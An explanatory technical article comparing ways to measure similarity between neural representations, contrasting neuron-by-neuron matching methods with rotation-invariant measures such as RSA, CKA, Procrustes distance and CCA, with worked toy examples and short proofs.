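# Comparing neural representations neuron by neuron or by geometry: unit matching versus CKA and RSA

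## What is compared when two neural representations are compared

A neural representation is the pattern of activity that a stimulus produces in a population of neurons, in a brain or an artificial neural network. Researchers compare representations to judge whether an artificial network is a good model of a brain region, or to find out how much of what a network learns depends on chance during training. Both kinds of study follow a plan that *Getting aligned on representational alignment* (Sucholutsky, Muttenthaler and colleagues, 2025) describes in general form. The experimenter presents the same stimuli to two systems, measures the internal responses of each, and applies a function that turns the two sets of measurements into a single score.

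One example is a macaque and a person looking at the same images. Electrodes record from neurons in the monkey's inferotemporal cortex, a region that supports object recognition. For the person, functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) tracks blood flow in the same region and gives one signal per voxel, a small block of tissue containing many neurons. Nobody knows which neuron in the monkey, if any, corresponds to which voxel in the person. Comparing two artificial networks of identical design raises the same problem. Training starts from random weights, so neuron 17 in one has no particular reason to resemble neuron 17 in the other.

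Matching measures search for a pairing between the neurons of the two populations and score how alike the paired neurons are. Two popular methods, representational similarity analysis (RSA) and centred kernel alignment (CKA), instead compare how the populations arrange the stimuli, without comparing individual neurons. They check whether the same stimuli are close together and the same stimuli far apart in both populations. Researchers in neuroscience and AI disagree about whether setting individual neurons aside loses anything important.

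A *unit* is one coordinate of a representation. It may be an artificial neuron, a channel in a convolutional network (a network that scans an image with small filters), a recorded neuron or an fMRI voxel. In a transformer, the usual design for language models, it may also be one dimension of the residual stream, the running vector to which each layer adds its output.

### The response matrix

The responses of N units to M stimuli form a table with M rows and N columns, called the response matrix X. The invented example below has four pictures and three units. Each number is a response relative to a resting level, so it can be negative.

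| Stimulus | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | 10 | 0 | 1 |
| Dog | 5 | 0 | 3 |
| Car | 0 | 10 | 4 |
| Truck | 0 | 5 | 9 |

Each column is a unit's *tuning curve*, its responses across all the stimuli. Unit 1 responds to animals, unit 2 to vehicles, and unit 3 more strongly to larger objects. *Neural tuning and representational geometry* (Kriegeskorte and Wei, 2021) explains that the term compares a neuron to a radio that picks out one station. Its classic example is David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel's work on the primary visual cortex of cats, where many neurons fire most for an edge at one orientation and gradually less as the edge turns away from it. The firing rate forms a bell-shaped curve when plotted against orientation. Cats and trucks have no such natural order, so here the tuning curve is only a list of numbers, though it is still called a curve.

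Each row gives the whole population's response to one stimulus. The cat's row, (10, 0, 1), is a point in a space with three axes, one for each unit. The dog's point is about 5.4 away from the cat's, and the car's is about 14.5 away from the cat's. The distances and angles between all the rows make up the *representational geometry*.

Tuning curves determine the geometry, because the distances are computed entirely from them. Kriegeskorte and Wei show how much the shape of the curves can matter, using populations of neurons that encode the orientation of an edge. If each neuron has a narrow curve, two edges 30 degrees apart may drive entirely different neurons, so their points are as far apart as those for edges at right angles. Broad curves overlap, so the points for edges 30 degrees apart are much closer together than those for edges at right angles. The population with narrow curves is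 good at telling similar edges apart, while the one with broad curves is more sensitive to large differences.

The converse does not hold: the geometry leaves the tuning curves open.

### Reordering and rotating the units

The mildest change to a response matrix is a *permutation*, which reorders its columns. Three units have only six possible orderings. Reordering the units preserves both the set of tuning curves and the distances between rows.

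A *rotation* does more. It keeps the cloud of stimulus points rigid and turns it about the origin while the axes stay put. In matrix terms it multiplies X on the right by an orthogonal matrix Q, a square matrix for which $QQ^\top = I$, with I the identity matrix. (This definition also admits reflections, and permutations are a special case of it.) Each new column is then a weighted mixture of the old ones. Suppose that in the example the new unit 1 is 0.6 times the old unit 1 plus 0.8 times the old unit 2, the new unit 2 is −0.8 times the old unit 1 plus 0.6 times the old unit 2, and unit 3 stays as it was:

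| Stimulus | New unit 1 | New unit 2 | Unit 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | 6 | −8 | 1 |
| Dog | 3 | −4 | 3 |
| Car | 8 | 6 | 4 |
| Truck | 4 | 3 | 9 |

Unit 1 used to respond to animals only. Its successor responds to everything, a little more to the car than to the cat. Yet the distance from cat to car is still $\sqrt{209}$, or about 14.5, and the other five distances have not moved either. The reason takes one line. The table of inner products between rows is $XX^\top$, and after the rotation it is

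$$(XQ)(XQ)^\top = XQQ^\top X^\top = XX^\top .$$

Distances and angles depend on nothing but these inner products, so no rotation can alter them.

Khosla and Williams (2023) illustrate the same idea geometrically in *Soft Matching Distance*. Suppose three neurons respond to a stimulus that varies along one dimension, such as a bar of light sliding from left to right. The first neuron prefers the left, the second the middle and the third the right. As the bar slides, the population's response traces a path through three-dimensional space, swinging out along the first axis, then the second, then the third. Rotating this path preserves its length, its bends and the distance between any two points on it. But rotation changes the first neuron's tuning curve, which is the path's projection onto the first axis. A curve that had one hump may now rise, dip and rise again. The original orientation of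 the axes therefore can't be recovered from the path's shape alone.

Kriegeskorte and Wei point out that the geometry does not show how information is spread over the neurons, such as whether a few selective neurons carry the distinction between cats and cars or all of them carry a little of it. But if the noise in the responses is equally strong in every direction and does not depend on the stimulus, the geometry is enough to determine how well an observer with access to the whole population could tell any two stimuli apart. A researcher who wants to know what information a brain region makes available may therefore see the orientation of the axes as a detail.

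### Invariance as a decision

A similarity measure is *invariant* to a change if the change never alters the score. RSA and CKA are invariant to rotation of either response matrix or both. Matching measures are invariant to permutation but not to all rotations. *Generalized Shape Metrics on Neural Representations* (2021) calls requiring a one-to-one match between neurons the "most stringent notion" of representational similarity.

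When researchers choose an invariance, they choose which differences between representations to ignore. *Duality of Bures and Shape Distances with Implications for Comparing Neural Representations* (2023) uses the term "nuisance transformations" for the ignored changes. If these include rotations, the distance between a representation X and XQ must be zero for every orthogonal Q, however different their tuning curves look.

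Mathematics alone does not determine which transformations a similarity measure should ignore. Klabunde, Schumacher and colleagues (2023) say in *Similarity of Neural Network Models*, a survey of such measures, that the choice depends on the context, and they give an example where rotation should not be ignored. Some word embeddings, which represent each word as a list of numbers, have interpretable axes, such as a scale from "dark" to "bright". Rotating such an embedding destroys the meaning its designers gave those axes. For ordinary networks, the survey reports near agreement that permutations should be ignored, because the numbering of neurons is arbitrary, but opinions differ on other transformations.

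Permutations are a small subset of the orthogonal transformations, and these are a subset of the invertible linear transformations, which can also stretch and shear the cloud of points. A measure that is invariant to a larger set of transformations treats more representations as equivalent, sometimes too many. When a population has more units than there are stimuli, which is common, an invertible linear map can turn almost any response matrix into almost any other, so a measure invariant to all such maps would rate nearly all representations as identical.

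Two reasonable measures can therefore give opposite results for the same pair of systems. Sucholutsky and colleagues imagine one system that encodes a signal A in 99% of its neurons and a signal B in the remaining 1%, and another with the proportions reversed. Linear regression, which predicts the activity of one system from weighted sums of the other's, would rate them as identical, because its weights can amplify a faint signal without penalty. RSA would rate them as very dissimilar, because signal A dominates the distances in one system and signal B dominates them in the other. Both results are valid, since the systems carry the same information but devote different proportions of their neurons to each signal. Researchers have to decide which of these facts the score should reflect.

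### Two hypotheses about the axes

Whether a comparison should treat rotation as a nuisance is partly an empirical question. Khosla and Williams frame it as a choice between two hypotheses about networks trained independently from different random weights. Under the *convergent basis hypothesis* ("tuning matters"), such networks arrive at similar tuning curves, so many units in one have a recognisable counterpart in the other. Under the *arbitrary basis hypothesis* ("geometry is all you need"), the networks arrive at a similar geometry, but their axes are randomly rotated relative to each other. In *Privileged representational axes in biological and artificial neural networks*, Khosla, Srivastava and colleagues (2025) ask whether the tuning of biological neurons is arbitrary too.

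The weights of the next layer can undo a rotation of a layer's output, leaving the network's overall computation unchanged. This suggests that the axes, each of which corresponds to one unit, are arbitrary. But the axes may matter because most networks also apply a nonlinear function to each unit separately, such as one that replaces negative values with zero, and this function acts along the axes and not along other directions.

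A high CKA or RSA score is expected under both hypotheses, since networks with matching tuning curves also have matching geometries, so it cannot decide between them. A *rotation test* can. The experimenter pairs up the units of two systems, measures how well they match, then rotates one system's representation step by step, repeating the measurement. If the axes are arbitrary, the match should stay about the same, because the original axes are no better than any others. If the systems have converged on similar units, the match should fall.

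A system's units define a set of coordinate axes called its *native basis*. If a native basis differs reliably from random rotations of itself, it is a *privileged basis*. Privilege is a matter of degree, because native axes can match another system's axes better than random axes do but much less well than the best available rotation. *Partially canonical axes in large language model representations* (de Varda, D'Elia and colleagues, 2026) reports this intermediate result for 12 language models.

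### What "meaningful" can mean

People who disagree about whether single units are meaningful are often discussing different claims. De Varda and colleagues separate two that tend to be made together. The first, *convergence*, is that a unit's tuning recurs in other systems, whether these are copies of the network with different starting weights, networks of another design, or brains. A researcher can establish this by finding the unit's counterpart, without understanding the unit. The second, *content*, is that the tuning corresponds to something a person can name, such as the sentiment of a sentence or the number of a noun. To establish this, the researcher has to check the unit against an external label.

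Neither claim implies the other. A unit might appear in every network of a certain kind and have no clear description, or it might have an obvious label in one network and no counterpart in any other. A privileged unit also doesn't have to represent only one thing. Many units are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several apparently unrelated inputs. De Varda and colleagues point out that such a unit may still carry more information about some feature than a random mixture of all the units would, and they test for this.

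A third question is whether the system's computation depends on the unit. A tuning curve is a correlation between stimuli and responses, so a unit could follow a stimulus reliably while nothing downstream uses it. Researchers test for dependence by switching the unit off, which is called ablation, and seeing what the system can no longer do. The answer need not agree with the answers to the other two questions. Khosla and Williams note that most hidden units in deep networks have no discernible meaning but are nevertheless important for performance.

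The inputs that activate a unit can also be a poor guide to what the unit does. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) describes a neuron in Meta's language model Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct that adds the word "John" to the model's output on two unrelated prompts, one about the password-cracking program John the Ripper and one about the author of the fourth Gospel. An automated description of the inputs that activate this neuron does not mention John.

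These distinctions matter in practice for interpretability, which tries to work out how a network computes by examining its internal parts. De Varda and colleagues argue that if the axes are arbitrary, studying single neurons reveals nothing that studying random directions in the same space would not. If the axes are privileged, studying single neurons is justified, and a purely rotation-invariant analysis misses real structure.

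According to Shone and Dunlap, most current interpretability tools work with learned features or with directions that run across many units, rather than starting from neurons. This is in part because of *superposition*, the coding of more features than there are units, along overlapping directions. Cammarata's *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an October 2026 essay presented as a working hypothesis, challenges that consensus. It estimates from preliminary audits of one language model that roughly 90% of "neuron poles" (the positive or negative side of a neuron's activity) have one main job. A reply the following month, *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026), measured how many neurons a model must keep active on each token (a word or piece of a word) for its predictions to stay almost as good. Across four model families, the share fell as models grew, from 37.9% to 21.5%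 in Google's Gemma 3. But the number of neurons rose, and the largest Gemma 3 model needed about twenty times as many per token as the smallest. A larger model therefore has more neurons to interpret, even if each one has a clear label.

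## Measures that ignore rotation: RSA, CKA and Procrustes distance

Kriegeskorte, Mur and Bandettini (2008), in *Representational similarity analysis*, introduced RSA to compare brains, models, species and recording methods without first working out which units correspond. They suggested comparing tables of dissimilarities between stimuli instead of the activity patterns themselves. CKA and Procrustes distance use different calculations, but with one common exception, all three measures depend only on the product $XX^\top$, which rotation leaves unchanged.

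### RSA

Kriegeskorte and Kievit (2013), in *Representational geometry*, describe RSA in three steps. The researcher estimates the population's response to each stimulus, then computes a dissimilarity for every pair of stimuli and enters it in a table, the representational dissimilarity matrix (RDM). The last step is to correlate this table with the RDM of the other system. For the invented responses to a cat, a dog, a car and a truck, with ordinary (Euclidean) distance as the dissimilarity, the RDM is:

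| | Cat | Dog | Car | Truck |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | 0 | 5.4 | 14.5 | 13.7 |
| Dog | 5.4 | 0 | 11.2 | 9.3 |
| Car | 14.5 | 11.2 | 0 | 7.1 |
| Truck | 13.7 | 9.3 | 7.1 | 0 |

Each row and column of the table represents a stimulus, so three neurons and thirty thousand neurons both produce a four-by-four RDM if they respond to the same four pictures. Because the table is symmetric, M stimuli give M(M − 1)/2 separate numbers, which is six for these four pictures and 4,560 for the 96 stimuli in the fMRI study *Human Object-Similarity Judgments Reflect and Transcend the Primate-IT Object Representation*.

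RSA is a family of methods, since researchers choose both the dissimilarity and the way of comparing two RDMs. In *Comparing representational geometries using whitened unbiased-distance-matrix similarity*, Diedrichsen, Berlot and colleagues (2020) base the choice of comparison on what a model predicts. If it predicts only which pairs of stimuli are further apart than others, they recommend a rank correlation such as Spearman's, which uses only the order of the entries. Pearson's correlation also uses the size of the differences between entries, but ignores any constant added to all of them. Cosine similarity takes the zero point into account, so it suits data in which a distance of zero means that two patterns are the same.

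In noisy recordings, even two identical patterns will differ a little when measured, so noise inflates every distance. Comparing distances with Pearson's correlation removes this inflation if it is equal for all pairs. If it is unequal, the researcher can cross-validate by measuring the difference between two patterns in separate runs and multiplying the results, so that independent noise averages out. Diedrichsen and colleagues simulated recordings that contained only noise, slightly correlated between neighbouring conditions. Pearson's correlation on ordinary distances favoured one of two candidate models in about 77% of simulations. Cosine similarity on cross-validated distances chose each model half the time, as it should when there is no signal.

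### Linear CKA

*Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited* (Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues, 2019) proposed CKA for comparing layers of artificial networks. Linear CKA is identical to the RV coefficient, a statistic from the 1970s.

The calculation starts by centring the columns of each response matrix, which means subtracting each unit's average response across the stimuli. For the first system, the researcher then computes $XX^\top$, an M-by-M table of inner products between the responses to different stimuli. A large positive entry means that two stimuli push the population away from its average in the same direction. The second system, with response matrix Y, gives a table $YY^\top$ of the same size. Linear CKA is the cosine similarity of the two tables, each treated as one long list of numbers:

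$$\mathrm{CKA}(X,Y)=\frac{\sum_{i,j}(XX^\top)_{ij}\,(YY^\top)_{ij}}{\lVert XX^\top\rVert_F\,\lVert YY^\top\rVert_F}$$

Here $\lVert\cdot\rVert_F$ is the Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of the squared entries. The score runs from 0 to 1.

The numerator equals the trace (the sum of the diagonal entries) of $XX^\top YY^\top$. A trace stays the same when the last factor moves to the front, so the same score has a second form:

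$$\mathrm{CKA}(X,Y)=\frac{\lVert Y^\top X\rVert_F^2}{\lVert X^\top X\rVert_F\,\lVert Y^\top Y\rVert_F}$$

This version compares units instead of stimuli. Each entry of $Y^\top X$ is, up to a constant factor, the covariance between one unit of the second system and one unit of the first. So linear CKA compares every tuning curve in one system with every tuning curve in the other and adds up the squared covariances. One pair of units with a covariance of 10 contributes 100 to the numerator, and so do a hundred pairs with a covariance of 1. The total therefore can't distinguish matching units from overlapping mixtures of units.

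The K in CKA stands for kernel, a function that measures how similar two patterns are. Linear CKA uses the inner product as its kernel. Kornblith and colleagues also tried a kernel that falls towards zero as the distance between two patterns grows, and found similar results in most experiments. Rotation preserves distances, so it doesn't change this version of CKA either.

### Procrustes distance

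Procrustes distance measures how far apart two clouds of points remain after one of them has turned to fit the other as closely as possible. The researcher centres both response matrices, scales each to a Frobenius norm of 1, and finds the orthogonal matrix Q that brings them closest:

$$d(X,Y)=\min_{Q^\top Q=I}\lVert X-YQ\rVert_F$$

There is no need to search through rotations. Expanding the square gives

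$$\lVert X-YQ\rVert_F^2=\lVert X\rVert_F^2+\lVert Y\rVert_F^2-2\,\mathrm{tr}(X^\top YQ),$$

and only the last term depends on Q. A standard factorisation, the singular value decomposition, writes $X^\top Y$ as $U\Sigma V^\top$, where U and V have perpendicular columns of length 1 and Σ is diagonal with non-negative entries, the singular values. The trace is largest at $Q=VU^\top$, where it equals the sum of the singular values. This sum is the nuclear norm, written $\lVert\cdot\rVert_*$, and substituting it gives

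$$d(X,Y)=\sqrt{\lVert X\rVert_F^2+\lVert Y\rVert_F^2-2\lVert X^\top Y\rVert_*}$$

The original definition subtracts one matrix from the other, so both must have the same number of units. The nuclear-norm form allows different numbers of units because $X^\top Y$ can be rectangular, and Khosla and Williams prefer it for that reason. *Generalized Shape Metrics on Neural Representations* had handled unequal numbers of units by adding columns of zeros to the smaller matrix, or by reducing both matrices to the same number of principal components, the directions along which responses vary most.

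The numerator of linear CKA sums the squares of the same singular values, while Procrustes distance uses their plain sum, so the strongest shared directions count for more in CKA.

Procrustes distance is also a true metric, so it obeys the triangle inequality: the distance from A to C is never more than the distance from A to B plus the distance from B to C. Clustering methods often rely on this property, which RSA and CKA in their usual forms don't guarantee. *Generalized Shape Metrics* tested a standard RSA based on Spearman's correlation on recordings from 48 regions of the mouse brain and found violations for 14 of the 1,128 pairs of regions.

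### Why rotation makes no difference, and one exception

A measure ignores rotation of X if it depends on X only through $K = XX^\top$. In RSA, the squared distance between stimuli i and j is $K_{ii}+K_{jj}-2K_{ij}$, so rotation leaves the whole RDM unchanged, whichever correlation is used to compare RDMs. The first formula for CKA contains X only in the form $XX^\top$, and centring the columns before or after a rotation gives the same result. For Procrustes distance, $\lVert X\rVert_F^2$ is the sum of the diagonal of K, and the singular values of $X^\top Y$ are the square roots of the non-zero eigenvalues of $XX^\top YY^\top$. The same argument applies to rotations of Y.

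Harvey, Larsen and Williams (2023) sort most similarity measures into two groups. Some, including Procrustes distance, fit an explicit mapping between the units of two systems, while others, including RSA and CKA, compare stimulus-by-stimulus tables. The proof shows that measures in the two groups can still use the same information. *What Representational Similarity Measures Imply about Decodable Information* (2024) uses the fact that Procrustes distance exactly equals the Bures distance, which is defined directly on tables such as $XX^\top$ and $YY^\top$, without a mapping between units.

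The exception is RSA with correlation distance, which Kriegeskorte and Kievit list as a popular choice. This distance is 1 minus the Pearson correlation between two response patterns across units, so it runs from 0 for perfectly correlated patterns to 2 for exactly opposite ones. Computing it subtracts each pattern's mean across units, which they see as an advantage because it separates the pattern from the overall level of activity. But this subtraction removes the part of the pattern that lies along one direction, (1, 1, …, 1), in which all units rise and fall together. If a rotation turns the points relative to that direction, the subtraction removes a different part of each pattern, and the distances can change.

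In the invented example, the rotation that mixed units 1 and 2 reduces the correlation distance between cat and car from 1.85 to 0.65, so two nearly opposite patterns become moderately similar, while their Euclidean distance stays at 14.5. Correlation distance depends on $XJX^\top$, where $J=I-\tfrac{1}{N}\mathbf{1}\mathbf{1}^\top$ subtracts the mean across the N units and $\mathbf{1}$ is a column of ones. A rotation Q preserves this product for every X only if $QJQ^\top=J$, which means that Q must map the all-ones vector to itself or to its negative. Every permutation meets this condition, as do all rotations within the N − 1 dimensions orthogonal to that vector, but most other rotations do not. Papers that describe RSA as rotation-invariant are therefore right about Euclidean distance but not quite right about correlation distance.

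### When RSA and CKA agree

RSA with squared Euclidean distances and linear CKA depend on the same table of inner products, yet they usually give different scores for the same data. Williams (2024), in *Equivalence between representational similarity analysis, centered kernel alignment, and canonical correlations analysis*, traced the difference to a centring step that RSA lacks. Williams (2025), in *An Equivalence Between Representational Similarity Analysis and Centered Kernel Alignment*, states that centring both RDMs and comparing them by cosine similarity gives exactly the CKA score.

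The algebra is short. Let D be the RDM of squared distances and k the column of diagonal entries of K. Then

$$D=k\mathbf{1}^\top+\mathbf{1}k^\top-2K .$$

Centring multiplies D on both sides by $C=I-\tfrac{1}{M}\mathbf{1}\mathbf{1}^\top$, where $\mathbf{1}$ now has one entry per stimulus. This makes every row and column sum to zero. Since $C\mathbf{1}=0$, the first two terms vanish and

$$CDC=-2\,CKC .$$

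Linear CKA uses the table $CKC$, because centring $K$ on both sides is the same as centring the columns of $X$ first. The factor of $-2$ appears for both systems and cancels in the cosine.

An example shows how much the missing step can matter. Suppose two systems each have a single unit and see three stimuli, A, B and C. The first system's unit responds with 1, −1 and 0, and the second's with 1, 1 and −2. The squared distances for the pairs AB, AC and BC are 4, 1 and 1 in the first system, and 0, 9 and 9 in the second.

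| Comparison | Score |
|---|---|
| Linear CKA | 0 |
| Cosine similarity of the uncentred RDMs | 1/3 |
| Pearson's correlation of the RDMs | −1 |

CKA is zero because the two tuning curves are uncorrelated. Pearson's correlation is −1 because the pair that is furthest apart in the first system is the closest in the second. Pearson's correlation subtracts one overall mean from the distances rather than centring every row and column. Williams gives a three-stimulus example with the same CKA and Pearson scores, and notes that no arrangement of three points in a plane can bring the uncentred cosine score below 1/3. A reader who takes zero to mean "no similarity" would interpret 1/3 as some similarity. Williams counts this in favour of centring, but leaves open whether RSA should always include it.

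Diedrichsen and colleagues had already arrived at linear CKA from the statistics of RSA. They started from the fact that the entries of an RDM are not independent measurements. The cat–dog and cat–car distances both involve the response to the cat, so an error in that response affects both. If all responses carry independent noise and don't truly differ, the estimates of two distances that share a stimulus have a correlation of 0.25. *Whitening* the RDMs transforms their entries so that the errors become uncorrelated and equally large. With ordinary squared distances and independent, equal noise, the cosine similarity of the whitened RDMs equals linear CKA.

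They also warn that whitened scores tend to be much higher than Pearson correlations between RDMs, and are often close to 1 for most models. They suggest comparing each score with that of a null model in which all stimuli are equally distinct. A CKA of 0.9 is hard to interpret without such a baseline, and it can't be compared directly with an RSA correlation.

The equivalence does not cover versions of RSA that use Spearman's correlation, which Williams leaves out because they are hard to analyse mathematically. For CKA with a distance-based kernel, the equivalent form of RSA first transforms the distances so that large ones level off.

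### Looser measures: linear regression and CCA

Some measures ignore more than rotation. One is *linear regression*, often under the name linear predictivity. Its score is the share of the variance in X that the best weights B on Y's units can predict:

$$R^2=1-\frac{\min_B\lVert X-YB\rVert_F^2}{\lVert X\rVert_F^2}$$

Applying any invertible linear map to Y leaves this score unchanged, because the regression weights can undo it. Rotating X also leaves the score unchanged, but stretching X along some directions can change it by altering how much each direction contributes to the total variance. The score is therefore invariant to more transformations of the predictor, Y, than of the target, X, and swapping the two generally changes it.

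*Canonical correlation analysis* (CCA) treats both systems alike. It finds a weighted sum of the first system's units and a weighted sum of the second's that correlate as strongly as possible. It then finds more pairs of sums, each uncorrelated with the earlier ones, and averages the correlations or their squares. Applying an invertible linear map to either system doesn't change the score, because the same weighted sums are still available.

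The next layer's weights can undo any invertible linear map, not only a rotation. According to Klabunde and colleagues, Raghu and others argued that a measure should therefore ignore all such maps. Kornblith and colleagues accept that the argument is intuitive but prove that such a measure can't distinguish between representations once there are as many units as stimuli.

Suppose X and Y both have M rows and N columns, with N at least as large as M, and the rows of each matrix are linearly independent. Adding N − M suitable rows to X makes a square, invertible matrix X′, and the same can be done for Y to make Y′. The matrix $A=X'^{-1}Y'$ is then invertible, and $X'A=Y'$. The first M rows of this equation say that $XA=Y$. For any third representation Z, a measure s that ignores invertible linear maps must therefore give

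$$s(X,Z)=s(XA,Z)=s(Y,Z).$$

X and Y get the same score against everything, whatever the units respond to.

With centred data, the problem arises with one fewer unit, because centring removes a dimension. In the invented example, centring the responses to the four pictures leaves three dimensions, and the tuning curves of the three units span them all. CCA would therefore give a perfect match with any other three units whose centred tuning curves were linearly independent, even if their responses were random numbers. Using more stimuli may not solve this, because, as Kornblith and colleagues point out, some convolutional networks have layers with more units than there are images in the whole training set.

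They also object that CCA discards the scale of each direction. The formulas make this visible. Let $u_i$ be the i-th principal component of the first system, written as a list of scores across stimuli and scaled to length 1, and let $\lambda_i$ be the variance it accounts for, up to a constant factor. Let $v_j$ and $\mu_j$ be the same for the second system. When the units of each system have linearly independent tuning curves, the average squared CCA correlation is

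$$\frac{1}{N_X}\sum_{i,j}\langle u_i,v_j\rangle^2,$$

where $N_X$ is the number of units in the smaller system and the angle brackets denote an inner product. Linear CKA contains the same terms with weights:

$$\frac{\sum_{i,j}\lambda_i\mu_j\langle u_i,v_j\rangle^2}{\sqrt{\sum_i\lambda_i^2}\sqrt{\sum_j\mu_j^2}}.$$

CCA gives equal weight to agreement on a component that explains 40% of the variance and agreement on one that explains 0.01%. Kornblith and colleagues consider this a mistake, because independently trained networks tend to share their large components. CKA gives more weight to components that explain more variance, but this means a few large components can dominate the score.

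*Generalized Shape Metrics* places Procrustes distance and CCA on a single scale. Whitening a response matrix gives all its directions equal variance, and finding the best rotation between two whitened matrices amounts to CCA. Without whitening, the same procedure gives a form of Procrustes distance, and partial whitening gives measures in between. The paper's experiments with convolutional networks also show that measures allowing more flexible alignments need more stimuli before their scores settle, because they can fit chance patterns in the sample.

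Matching measures are stricter than measures that ignore rotation. Every permutation of units is an orthogonal transformation, so the best orthogonal transformation always fits at least as well as the best permutation. Two representations can therefore have a small Procrustes distance even if their individual units don't match.

### What rotation invariance makes possible

Comparing two M-by-M tables requires only that both systems respond to the same M stimuli. The systems can differ in size, and one can consist of neurons and the other of voxels. Kriegeskorte and Kievit note that RSA avoids the need to map the units of one system onto those of the other, which is difficult and generally requires a separate set of experimental data. Researchers can also build an RDM from people's similarity judgements, the stimuli they confuse, or their reaction times, and compare it with the RDM of a brain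 region. Methods that pair units can't make this comparison, because the behavioural data have no units to pair.

Shah and Khosla (2025), in *Representational Alignment Across Model Layers and Brain Regions with Multi-Level Optimal Transport*, also give a principled reason to ignore rotation. Two networks may encode the same information with the same geometry but in different coordinates, and a strict comparison of units would understate their similarity. Shah and Khosla's main method still matches individual neurons, because rotation-invariant measures can't detect similarities in tuning, but they add a rotation-invariant version as an extension.

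Comparing systems of unequal size is also harder when only some of the units are recorded. Electrodes reach a small fraction of the neurons in a brain region, whereas a researcher can read out every unit of an artificial layer. Chun, Canatar and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Neural Representation Alignment from Sparsely Sampled Inputs and Features*, found that the usual ways of estimating CKA correct for a limited number of stimuli but not of neurons, and that the resulting bias depends on the geometry of the representation. A CKA score between a brain region and a network layer can therefore depend partly on how many neurons the experimenters recorded.

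## Measures that pair individual neurons

A matching measure starts from a table with one row for each unit of the first system and one column for each unit of the second. Each entry gives the similarity of two tuning curves, usually their Pearson correlation across the stimuli. In this invented example, systems A and B have three units each:

| | B1 | B2 | B3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.1 |
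| A2 | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| A3 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.6 |

Linear CKA sums the squares of all entries in a similar table of covariances. Matching measures use only some of the entries and differ in the rule for choosing them.

In *Convergent Learning* (2015), Li, Yosinski and colleagues built such tables for four image-recognition networks with the same design but different random starting weights. They chose correlation because it doesn't depend on how strongly a unit responds overall. Since correlation can miss some kinds of dependence, they repeated the pairing with mutual information, which measures how much one unit's response reveals about another's. Seven of the eight best-matched pairs in the first layer stayed the same. The units in their convolutional layers are channels, which respond at every position in an image, so each combination of image and position counts as a separate stimulus.

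### One-to-one matching

One-to-one matching gives each unit one partner that no other unit shares. In the table, this means choosing one entry from each row and each column so that their sum is as large as possible. Choosing the largest entry first can make the sum smaller. Pairing A1 with B1 leaves A2 with two poor options, and the best average is then 0.57. Pairing A1 with B2 and A2 with B1 raises the average to 0.70.

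The same idea gives a distance. It looks for the reordering of Y's columns that brings them closest to X's:

$$d_{\mathcal P}(X,Y)=\min_{P}\lVert X-YP\rVert_F$$

Here P is a permutation matrix, a square matrix of zeros and ones with exactly one 1 in each row and column. The formula is the same as for Procrustes distance, but with permutation matrices in place of orthogonal matrices.

Nobody could try every permutation. The first layer of the networks that Li and colleagues trained has 96 channels, which have about $10^{150}$ possible orderings. But the squared distance is a sum of separate costs, one for each pair:

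$$\lVert X-YP\rVert_F^2=\sum_i\lVert x_i-y_{\sigma(i)}\rVert^2,$$

where $x_i$ is the tuning curve of unit i and $\sigma(i)$ is the number of its partner. Minimising such a sum is the *assignment problem*, which also arises in allocating workers to jobs. *Generalized Shape Metrics on Neural Representations* solves it with an algorithm whose running time grows with the cube of the number of units.

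One-to-one distance is symmetric, because reversing the permutation turns a match of Y to X into an equally good match of X to Y. It also satisfies the triangle inequality. Take a third system Z, and let P be the best reordering of Z to fit X, and R the best reordering of Y to fit Z. Applying R and then P to Y gives

$$\lVert X-YRP\rVert_F\le\lVert X-ZP\rVert_F+\lVert ZP-YRP\rVert_F=d_{\mathcal P}(X,Z)+d_{\mathcal P}(Z,Y).$$

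The last step works because reordering Z and YR in the same way doesn't change the distance between them. RP is also a permutation, so the best permutation brings Y at least as close to X as RP does. *Generalized Shape Metrics* proves more generally that a set of orthogonal transformations gives a true metric in this way if it contains the inverse of each of its members and the combination of any two.

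The main limitation is that both systems must have the same number of units.

### Semi-matching

One-to-one matching can also force bad pairs. Li and colleagues imagine that one network uses six units to represent human faces and another uses five to cover the same range. Five pairs may match well, but the sixth unit has to take whatever partner is left over, which may have nothing to do with faces. *Semi-matching* lets each unit take its best partner even if another unit has already taken it:

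$$s_{\text{semi}}(X,Y)=\frac{1}{N_X}\sum_{i}\max_j\,\mathrm{corr}(x_i,y_j)$$

In the invented table, B1 is the best match for both A1 and A2, and the average from A to B is 0.73. Semi-matching never scores lower than one-to-one matching, because it maximises the same sum with fewer constraints. It also allows populations of different sizes. But it isn't symmetric. A1 is the best match for both B1 and B2, and the average from B to A is 0.77.

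Khosla and Williams give an example of a more serious problem. Networks X and Y have three units each, and no unit in X correlates with any unit in Y. A larger network, Z, contains copies of all six units. Semi-matching gives X and Y a score of 0, but each scores 1 with Z. A reader who sees that X and Y both match Z perfectly may wrongly conclude that they match each other. A wide layer tends to look similar to other layers because it offers so many possible partners for their units.

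Even if each unit in X must have its own partner in Z, with the rest of Z's units unused, X and Y each still get a perfect score with Z.

### Soft matching

Khosla and Williams solved this problem with optimal transport, the mathematics of moving material from one set of places to another at the lowest cost. Each population has a total mass of 1, divided equally among its units. A unit in X must therefore send out a mass of $1/N_X$, and a unit in Y must receive $1/N_Y$. Units can split their mass between several partners. Moving mass between two units costs the squared distance between their tuning curves, multiplied by the amount moved. The soft-matching distance is the square root of the lowest possible total cost:

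$$d_{\text{soft}}(X,Y)=\sqrt{\min_{T}\sum_{i,j}T_{ij}\lVert x_i-y_j\rVert^2}$$

The transport plan T lists the mass that moves from each unit in X to each unit in Y. Its entries can't be negative, each row sums to $1/N_X$, and each column sums to $1/N_Y$.

There is also a correlation form:

$$s_{\text{soft}}(X,Y)=\max_{T}\sum_{i,j}T_{ij}\,\mathrm{corr}(x_i,y_j)$$

If every tuning curve has mean zero and length 1, the squared distance between two curves is 2 minus twice their correlation. The same plan is therefore best for both forms, and $d_{\text{soft}}^2=2-2s_{\text{soft}}$.

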